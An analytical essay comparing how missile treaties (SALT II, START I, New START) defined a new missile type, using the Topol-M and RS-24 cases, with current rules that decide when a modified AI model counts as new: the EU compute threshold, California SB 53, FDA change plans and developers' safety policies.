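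Progress on weighing was also slow. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 38* (1996), signed by the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, came more than five years after the promise in Geneva to find a method, but it still did not contain one. It required only that the parties agree on a method within a year after any of them proposed it.

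## How has the rule fared since 1991?

START I's definition first mattered for the missile that replaced the SS-25. Russia calls the SS-25 Topol and its successor Topol-M. On 18 October 1993 Russia declared Topol-M a variant of the existing SS-25 type, which is why it appears in treaty papers as "RS-12M, Variant 2". It was therefore not a new type under the treaty, even though the United States gave it a separate number, the SS-27, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Approves Topol-M; Warns Missile Could Defeat U.S. Defense* (2000).

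### Topol-M, ten kilograms short of new

The figures below show why Topol-M could remain a variant. Most are treaty data that Podvig reproduced in *Is RS-24 a new missile?* (2007), a post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The throw-weights come from Sokov's *Modernization Of Strategic Nuclear Weapons In Russia*.

| Parameter | Topol | Topol-M | Change | START I threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
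| Stages and propellant | 3, solid | 3, solid | None | Any change |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | 10% |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | 10% |
| First-stage length | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | 10% |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | +21%, if first-stage length also changes by 5% |

Topol-M came closest on throw-weight. Its first stage already differed enough in length, so another ten kilograms of throw-weight would have made it a new type. But Sokov's figures are round numbers, and the real margin may have been larger or smaller. The result also depends on which first-stage length is used. The table uses the one that the treaty prescribed for confirming new types. By the other length in the same data, 8.10 meters for Topol and 8.04 for Topol-M, the two differ by less than one percent.

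Podvig thought the fit was close because the negotiators wrote the definition so that Topol-M could "pretend to be a 'variant'" of a missile from which it really differed. The letters of June 1991 suggest otherwise, since Gorbachev had asked for a threshold of 15 percent, which would have made Topol-M new. Perhaps Moscow wanted the option of calling the missile new, lost it when the threshold rose to 21 percent, and then kept the payload within what START I allowed for an existing type. It had time to do so, because President Boris Yeltsin didn't make the final decision to develop Topol-M until February 1993. By then Russia had also signed START II, a follow-on treaty that would have banned ICBMs with multiple warheads, so it had little to gain from the separate warhead count that a new type would receive.

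Under SALT II, the 20 percent increase in throw-weight would have been enough to make Topol-M a new type, although its other measurements had all changed by no more than five percent.

Topol-M's short test program gives some support to calling it a variant of Topol. Sokov reports that Russia deployed the first two missiles in December 1997 after four flight tests, while the Soviet Union had usually needed 15 to 20 for a new type. Fewer tests were enough partly because Topol-M reused Topol's technology, though Russia was also short of money.

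Inspectors still had to be able to recognize the new variant, so in October 1994 the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission gave them separate first-stage dimensions for it, 6.9 by 1.86 meters, alongside the SS-25's 7.4 by 1.80. The Federation of American Scientists' guide also lists 1.86 meters for the SS-25's first stage, probably because it confuses the two missiles. If so, the SS-25 was more than five percent narrower than the SS-13, which strengthens the old American case against the SS-25.

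### The RS-24 Yars

Topol-M's classification as a variant of the Topol became a problem for Russia when it wanted to put several warheads on the missile. START II never entered into force, but START I still barred both sides from raising the number of warheads attributed to a type, and the Topol type counted as carrying one.

On 29 May 2007 Russia tested a missile it called the RS-24, later known as Yars. Podvig suspected from the start that it was a Topol-M with several warheads. He wrote in *Russia tested a new missile* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2007) that the new name might be "a cosmetic measure" to avoid a direct conflict with START I. By July he had confirmation that the missile was a Topol-M with a new front section. START I's definition of a new type ignored the front section, so the most important change did not count toward making the missile new.

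Whether the RS-24 was legal therefore depended on which missile it was compared with. It needed a throw-weight of at least 1,210 kilograms to count as new relative to Topol, less than one percent more than Topol-M already had. It could not qualify on throw-weight relative to Topol-M if the two had the same first stage, as they apparently did. The treaty's wording favored the Russian side, because it required a new type to differ from "each type declared previously" and Russia had never declared Topol-M as a separate type.

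SALT II's fixed baseline had stopped countries from enlarging a missile in small steps, but under START I's baseline they could benefit from doing so. Russia could raise the throw-weight by 20 percent, call the result a variant, and then add one percent more to get a new type with a new warhead count.

Russia did not have to prove even that one percent before START I expired. It declared the RS-24 a prototype, and a country did not have to declare a prototype's throw-weight or number of warheads until it had tested more than 20 of the missiles or deployed them. START I was due to expire in December 2009, so Russia could wait until then. However, a prototype still had to be a new type, and Russia had to report its size and launch weight immediately. If Topol-M was the right baseline, the RS-24 was probably already a violation.

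The United States chose not to press the point. The U.S. Government's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) used the Russian label, "RS-24 ICBM prototype", and accepted arrangements for monitoring it. Russia converted a Topol-M test launcher for the RS-24 by replacing only cabling and boxes of launch equipment. Monitors at the factory gate could recognize an RS-24 canister by a removable red section at the front and a four-digit number painted on its side. These details suggest how similar the missiles were, but the statement did not address whether the RS-24 met the definition of a new type. Podvig was not surprised by Washington's restraint, since the administration did not intend to extend the treaty.

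START I expired without resolving whether the RS-24 Yars was a new type. The survey *Russian nuclear forces, 2024* (2024) dates the missile's first deployment to 2010, after START I had ended and before New START took effect. New START then listed the RS-24 by name as an existing type, so Russia never had to show that the missile met START I's criteria for a new one.

Outsiders were slow to learn even how many warheads the RS-24 carried. Reports in 2007 ranged from three to six. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *RS-24 warheads* (2011), Podvig estimated three and quoted a Russian general, Vladimir Popovkin, as saying that "Topol-M" could carry at most three. Podvig took him to mean the RS-24. If that is right, a senior Russian official was still using the old name for a missile his government had declared new. The 2024 survey lists four warheads for the RS-24.

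The Russian and Western names divide the three missiles differently. Russia treated Topol-M as a version of Topol and Yars as a new missile. The 2024 survey lists Topol-M as SS-27 Mod 1 and Yars as SS-27 Mod 2, and the Federation of American Scientists also describes the SS-27 as one missile introduced in two phases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Missile Overview*, however, calls Yars the SS-29, a number that the survey gives to the Sarmat.

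### A threshold of three percent

New START, signed in 2010, had a simpler definition in its Protocol, which no longer included launch weight or throw-weight. As under START I, a new missile had to differ in at least one respect from every type already declared. A change in the number of stages or the type of propellant still counted, as did a difference of more than three percent in the missile's length without the front section, the length of its first stage, or the diameter of its first stage.

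They chose three percent because it was the tolerance for inspection measurements. If an inspector's measurement came within three percent of the declared figure, the missile counted as the one declared, so a missile became new at about the point where an inspector would no longer accept it as the old one. START I had called for evidence of substantial engineering work, and had used a difference of more than three percent only to identify a variant.

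When it appeared, Topol-M would have counted as a new type under New START's criteria. Measured without the front section, it was 3.2 percent shorter than Topol. It was also 3.3 percent wider, which put it only six millimeters over the diameter threshold. If Yars had the same measurements as Topol-M, it would still have had trouble qualifying as a new type by size. The negotiators avoided that problem by naming Yars in the treaty, much as SALT II had dealt with the SS-16.

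Dropping weight from the definition made compliance easier to check. Inspectors can measure the length of a motor, whereas the parties to START I had gone years without agreeing on how to weigh a missile. But it also let a country greatly increase a missile's throw-weight without creating a new type, as long as its dimensions, stages and propellant stayed the same.

### Why the label mattered less

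New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains. If a country had 100 missiles of one type, 60 carrying four warheads and 40 carrying one, they would count as 280 warheads. START I's method would normally count every missile as carrying the type's maximum of four, for a total of 400.

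A country could no longer get a better warhead count by relabeling a missile. A Yars with four warheads counted as four whether it was classed as a new type or a modified Topol-M. Removing warheads lowered the total immediately, without the special allowance that START I had required.

The new-type label still had some uses. The owner had to report a new type's technical characteristics and exhibit the missile so the other side could confirm them. As under START I, a prototype also stayed outside the treaty's main limits. But since the label brought no extra warheads, the negotiators had much less reason to make it hard to obtain. A low threshold also helped the other side, which would get to see a missile after a fairly small change.

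Counting real warheads depended on inspections, however, since satellites could not do it.

### New kinds of weapons

The definition of a new type compared ICBMs with other ICBMs and SLBMs with other SLBMs. A weapon that was neither had no declared missile to be compared with, so Article V of New START included a separate clause on new *kinds* of strategic offensive arms. A side that believed such a weapon was emerging could raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. START I had given each side a similar right.

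The clause guaranteed only a discussion. It did not ban the weapon, suspend its development or automatically bring it under the treaty's limits.

Russia's newer weapons showed the difference between a new type and a new kind. Russia deployed one of them, the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle, on an existing ICBM, the SS-19. The SS-19 was already subject to New START, although one could argue that a missile carrying a glider falls outside the treaty's definition of a ballistic missile, which required a ballistic path for most of the flight. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces recorded in November 2019 that Russia had shown Avangard "to maintain viability" of the treaty.

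Russia was also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an autonomous underwater vehicle, neither of which needed an ICBM to carry it. Two senior American officials told the Senate in May 2019 that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count under New START. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts then wanted to extend the treaty first and negotiate over these weapons later, since most would not enter service until late in the 2020s, while others wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to count them. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years without adding a new category for these weapons.

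### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and inspections and regular data exchanges did not resume. The treaty permitted only one extension, of up to five years, so it ended in February 2026.

Either government may still choose to stay within the treaty's limits, but it could reverse that policy without breaking a treaty. It also would not need a definition of a new type, because it can stay below 1,550 warheads without deciding whether a modified missile is new.

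New START's definition of a new type no longer binds Russia or the United States. START I's definition lapsed in 2009, and SALT II's never entered into force. If either country now lengthens a missile's first stage by four percent, none of these treaties requires it to tell the other, let alone exhibit the missile.

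## Which existing rules say when a changed AI model is a new one?

The European Union has set a numerical threshold for how much a changed AI model must differ to count as new, but it applies only when someone other than the original developer makes the change. California requires a new report on a "substantially modified" model and leaves large developers to explain how they interpret that term. The leading developers once promised to repeat their safety tests whenever a model grew by a set multiple, but later replaced those numbers with broader wording.

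SALT II banned a second new type of missile, whereas all of these rules allow new AI models but attach duties such as documentation, safety tests or a public report. Developers therefore usually have a reason to say a changed model isn't new, as the Soviet Union said of the SS-25.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its preamble says that people may modify or fine-tune these models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how much change makes a model new.

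The European Commission, which enforces the chapter, addressed this question in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the "provider" of the modified model, and so takes on the Act's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

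If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. For other models it is 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

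The Commission chose a fraction of the original compute because the same additional training takes more compute on a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If a modifier retrains all of a model's weights, their number is the same before and after, so it drops out of the comparison. The test is then whether the modifier has trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer.

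### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model is general-purpose but falls below the threshold for systemic risk. A software company then trains the model further and sells the result.

| Company's further training | Compute used | Share of original | Does the company become the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
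| 4 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 27% | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | Yes |

The limit is five trillion tokens. If the company could not find out or estimate the original compute, the substitute threshold would apply, and the limit would fall by a factor of 63, to about 79 billion tokens. Under the EU rule, not knowing the baseline therefore usually hurts the modifier, who has a reason to find out the real figure. In the SS-25 dispute, ignorance of the baseline helped the Soviet side.

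Even known figures may be rough, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. If both estimates in the first row of the table were off by that much in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as 14 percent or as high as 50 percent.

The result also depends on which compute a developer has to count. For models with systemic risk, the total includes the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes compute used for safety testing, for research that produces only knowledge, and for training a larger model that the developer distills into a smaller one. This last exclusion is one reason to doubt that compute is a good measure of change.

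When a company crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need only cover the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The guidelines do not specify whether several modifications add up. If two companies modify a model in turn, each using 20 percent of the original compute, their combined compute exceeds the threshold but neither company's does alone. The guidelines also do not settle who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

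The rule has probably affected few companies. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third of the original compute, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those fail.

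### When developers retrain their own models

The one-third rule does not apply to a developer that retrains its own model. In an early set of questions and answers, the European Commission said that different stages of development do not make different models. In April 2025, it proposed an exception for large changes.

That draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), divided a developer's releases into "distinct models" and "model versions". A new large pretraining run always produced a distinct model. A modification could also produce one if it used more compute than a third of a fixed threshold. That third was roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the general duties and roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the duties on systemic risk.

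The final guidelines dropped the exception. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and all later training by the developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm's comparison of the two texts, concludes that such training "never" creates a new model.

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and later another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Under the draft, the second stage would have produced a distinct model, with its own documentation and risk assessment. Under the final text, whether the same weights count as a new model depends on who did the reinforcement learning. The original developer would still have the old model, but another company would become the provider of a new one, because it would have used 40 percent of the original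 compute.

A reasonable argument for this is that the Act already requires the original developer to keep its documentation current and assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, while a downstream modifier may have no such duties until it becomes a provider. The disadvantage is that no amount of retraining by the developer automatically requires a complete new assessment. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly makes up for this with a provision that developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

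Whether a model counts as new also affects its compliance deadline. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and that deadline applies throughout a model's life. A developer that released a model in July 2025 can therefore use the later deadline even if it heavily retrained the model in 2026, but not for a model it made with a new pretraining run that year.

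The Commission also loosened the test for downstream modifiers. Under the draft's fixed threshold, the software company in the example would have become a provider after training on fewer than 8 billion tokens. The final rule raises that limit to 5 trillion tokens, more than 600 times as many.

The draft had a second test, missing from the final text, for a modifier whose work pushed a model's total compute past 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total passes that threshold, even though the added compute is only 22 percent of the original. The draft would have given the company the duties for systemic risk. By the indicator in the final guidelines, it would not have them, although the Commission could still find that the model's risk had changed significantly.

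### California's "substantially modified" model

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

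A model can therefore become a frontier model through post-training. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. Every later version is also above it, so the threshold can't be used to distinguish one version from the next.

SB 53 uses a verbal test for later versions of a model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

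The law requires these large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a new report. The law does not define the term itself. This is as if the missile treaties had let each side write its own definition of a new type, as long as it published the definition. Outsiders can at least check whether a developer follows its stated criteria and see if it loosens them.

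California could have borrowed a definition from one of its earlier laws. According to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, that law requires developers to disclose information about their training data, both for new generative AI systems and for substantial modifications of them. It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The definition is vague, but it clearly depends on the effect of the training, however little compute the developer used.

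A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not subject to SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

### The number in California's vetoed bill

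An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a numerical test for fine-tuning. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. A copy fine-tuned with less would have been a "derivative", and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it.

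For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ is almost the same as the EU rule, since it is 30 percent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁷, it would be only 3 percent, while the EU's threshold would rise to 3.3 × 10²⁶. A fixed number is better if the concern is that a certain amount of training can add a dangerous ability to any capable model, while a fraction is better if the concern is that a model has changed so much that the original developer's tests no longer describe it.

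SB 1047 would also have attached much heavier duties to the label. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists several that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a mistake about which models are new would matter less than under the vetoed bill.

### New York and the federal government

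New York's RAISE Act covered distillation, which the other rules mostly do not address. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This clause could cover a model that needed far less compute than the original because it was derived from a frontier model, whereas SALT II did not consider which missile another was derived from.

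Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In January 2025, the federal Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had openly published the weights. Like California's threshold, this one mainly measured a model's total training computation and was not designed to measure how much one version differed from another. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

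An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). The release of a model therefore triggers review. If every update counted as a release, a developer that improved its model monthly would almost always have a version under review. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how it treats updates.

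### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a working system for retrained models in medical devices. Its ordinary rules for most devices require a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its software could therefore need to submit a new application for many updates.

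In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. In its final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

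Suppose a company sells software that finds possible tumors in chest scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner and send the new version to hospitals, as long as that version still finds at least 90 percent of the tumors in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that finds only 88 percent cannot go to hospitals, even if the retraining was minor. If the original authorization covered only adults, the company must go back to the FDA to use the software on children.

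The test depends on what the change does and whether the manufacturer planned for it, so the amount of retraining does not matter in itself. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The law allows that comparison only with the version of the existing device that the FDA originally authorized, not one that its owner later changed under a plan. This prevents a chain of comparisons in which each new device resembles the last update but differs greatly from anything the FDA has reviewed.

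The AI Act has a similar provision for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. According to a European Commission FAQ, a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

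A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Mayer Brown, systems already in service on those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. This gives their owners a reason to describe a redesign as a minor improvement.

Advance approval works best when a product has a narrow purpose. The tumor software's maker can list the likely changes and choose a test for each. The developer of a general-purpose model would find this much harder, because reinforcement learning meant to make the model better at programming could also make it better at finding security flaws.

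### When developers retest their own models

The largest AI developers have published safety policies that commit them to testing their models for dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, lists the timing and frequency of these tests among the elements the policies share. Tests may take place during training, before deployment and after deployment. A developer that keeps improving a model must decide when earlier test results no longer apply, which is much the same as deciding when the model has become new.

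The first policies used numerical thresholds to decide when a changed model counted as new. Most measured the change in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles the compute and uses a method twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold.

| Developer | Earlier trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. 2024: a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | February 2026: a risk report every three to six months, with further discussion if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those in the last report |
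| OpenAI | 2023: every twofold increase in effective compute during training | April 2025: a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold which existing safeguards do not address |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | September 2025: the first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

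The old triggers handled small steps sensibly. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small changes added up until the next full assessment. If each update increased effective compute by half, the total would be about 3.4 times the baseline after three updates and about 5.1 times after four, and the fourth update would trigger a new assessment. The six-month limit covered improvements that used little compute.

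Numerical rules also made lapses visible. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. An outsider could hardly tell whether a developer was three days late in deciding that a model was "significantly more capable".

But the numbers were difficult to apply, because effective compute is an estimate and frequent tests can be done poorly. Anthropic said it lengthened its interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. The later policies better address the real concern, which is what a model can do. OpenAI's policy, for example, specifically covers distilled models and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It also covers a change in how people can use an unchanged model, such as the release of its weights, which a compute trigger would miss.

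The weakness of the newer wording is that a developer may need to test a model to find out whether it has changed enough to need testing. Quick, cheap tests can help, but the developer still decides what counts as a meaningful improvement.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that depends on what counts as a new model. The company would wait 14 days before using certain new models for research on improving the capabilities of future ones. The wait was a first step toward a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the speed limit as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

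*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which the wait applies after the training of "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". That phrase does not specify a measure of capability, a minimum improvement, or whether the baseline is Anthropic's own best model or the best model from any company. If a competitor were ahead, Anthropic could build its most capable model yet without advancing the industry's frontier.

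The end of training is also hard to identify when a developer keeps improving a model. Suppose Anthropic finished a slightly better version every week and applied the wait to each one. Its researchers could still use the version from two weeks earlier, so their work would continue with a constant delay. If Anthropic decided that weekly improvements were too small to count, there would be no delay, however much the improvements added up to.

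Häggström, a critic of the company's plans, objected mainly to the length of the wait. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who cites Reuters. A longer wait would make the definition more important, because the developer would gain more by treating a new model as an update.

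### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Trigger | Baseline | Who must comply | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, modification by others (in use, not binding) | More than a third of the original training compute, as an indicator of significant change | Original model | Downstream modifier | Duties for the modification, plus risk duties if the original had systemic risk |
| EU guidelines, developer's own changes (in use, not binding) | New large pretraining run | Start of the earlier pretraining run | Original developer | Separate documentation and risk assessment |
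| EU rules on high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Substantial modification that the provider had not planned | System as first assessed | Provider | Possible new conformity assessment |
| California SB 53 (in force) | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Existing frontier model | Frontier developers | Public transparency report |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | Fixed amount | Whoever does the fine-tuning | Full duties of a developer |
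| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 (since amended) | Distillation costing over $5 million | A frontier model | Large developers | The same safety duties as for a frontier model |
| US export rule (withdrawn in 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with unpublished weights | Fixed amount | Exporters | License requirement |
| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Release of a top model | None made public | Participating developers | Government access up to 30 days before release |
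| FDA change plans (in force) | Significant change outside the authorized plan | Version the FDA authorized | Device manufacturers | New application |
| Developers' safety policies (voluntary) | Significant gain in capability, as the developer judges it | Models already assessed | The developer itself | New tests or a new risk discussion |
| Anthropic's wait (voluntary, from November 2026) | Model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | The frontier, without a stated measure | Anthropic | 14 days without using the model for capabilities research |

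## What in an AI model could stand in for length and throw-weight?

No known measurement of an AI model is both easy to check and closely tied to what the model can do. Missiles posed a milder version of this problem. An inspector can check a missile's length and diameter with simple tools, but a missile can become more dangerous without growing. Throw-weight describes what a missile can do, but the two governments still could not agree on the SS-13's throw-weight nearly twenty years after its first flight.

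The candidates for AI models range from descriptions of the object to descriptions of what it can do.

| Parameter | What it describes | Who can measure it | Does post-training change it? | Do new tools or prompts change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of weights | The object | Anyone with the model's files | Usually not | No |
| Distance between old and new weights | The object | Anyone with both sets of weights | Yes | No |
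| Added training compute | The effort behind a change | The developer, from its records | Yes | No |
| Base model's loss on fixed text | General ability before post-training | Anyone with the base model and the text | No | No |
| Scores on capability or hazard tests | What the system can do | Anyone with enough access to run the tests | Yes | Yes |

### Size, architecture and distance

A model's architecture is the plan of its network, including the number of layers and how they connect. Architecture and the number of weights are the closest equivalents to a missile's stages and propellant, because anyone with the model's files can determine them exactly. But post-training usually leaves both unchanged, so a rule based only on them would treat almost every later version of a model as the old type.

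Size is also a poor guide to capability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the model could work autonomously at a level that a few months earlier had required larger, more expensive models. A developer that wanted its model to count as new could add a layer that passes its input on unchanged, much as the STARS booster stopped counting as a Polaris when it gained a third stage.

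One can also compare the weights themselves. If w is the list of old weights and w′ the list of new ones, a natural measure is

relative distance = ‖w′ − w‖ ÷ ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If every weight changes by one percent, the distance is one percent. This looks like a five percent rule for dimensions, but a large distance doesn't always mean a large change in behavior. Suppose a tiny network has two internal units and adds their outputs together. One unit has weights 3 and 1, and the other has weights 1 and 3. Swapping the units changes all four numbers, for a relative distance of 89 percent (4 ÷ √20), but the network gives exactly the same answers as before.

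A small distance doesn't show that the model's abilities have barely changed, either. A developer can penalize movement away from the old weights during training to look for the most useful change within a given limit. The formula also requires two lists of the same length, so it can't compare a model with a smaller network distilled from it.

### How loosely compute tracks capability

Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts and record it as the run proceeds, which makes it attractive to regulators. But the same amount of compute can produce very different gains.

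Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected early evidence of this. They reviewed published techniques for improving a model after pretraining and converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C performs as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

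One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and about 20 times the training compute. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have, but took only about 0.1 percent of the compute used in the original training. Other techniques gave similar results.

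| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations (a form of distillation) | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | About 5 in science and engineering, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
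| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The most compute-intensive change in the survey used about a tenth of the original training compute, so none would have reached the EU's one-third threshold.

These gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds that depend on which models other researchers had tested. A large gain on one benchmark also doesn't mean a model is better at everything. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

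On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he thought outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Many of the strongest models may therefore fall below the threshold in California's law. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

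*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, notes that the disclosed figure includes post-training, which makes it more striking. But a reply there points out that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure therefore shows that a model can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations, but not that compute has stopped mattering.

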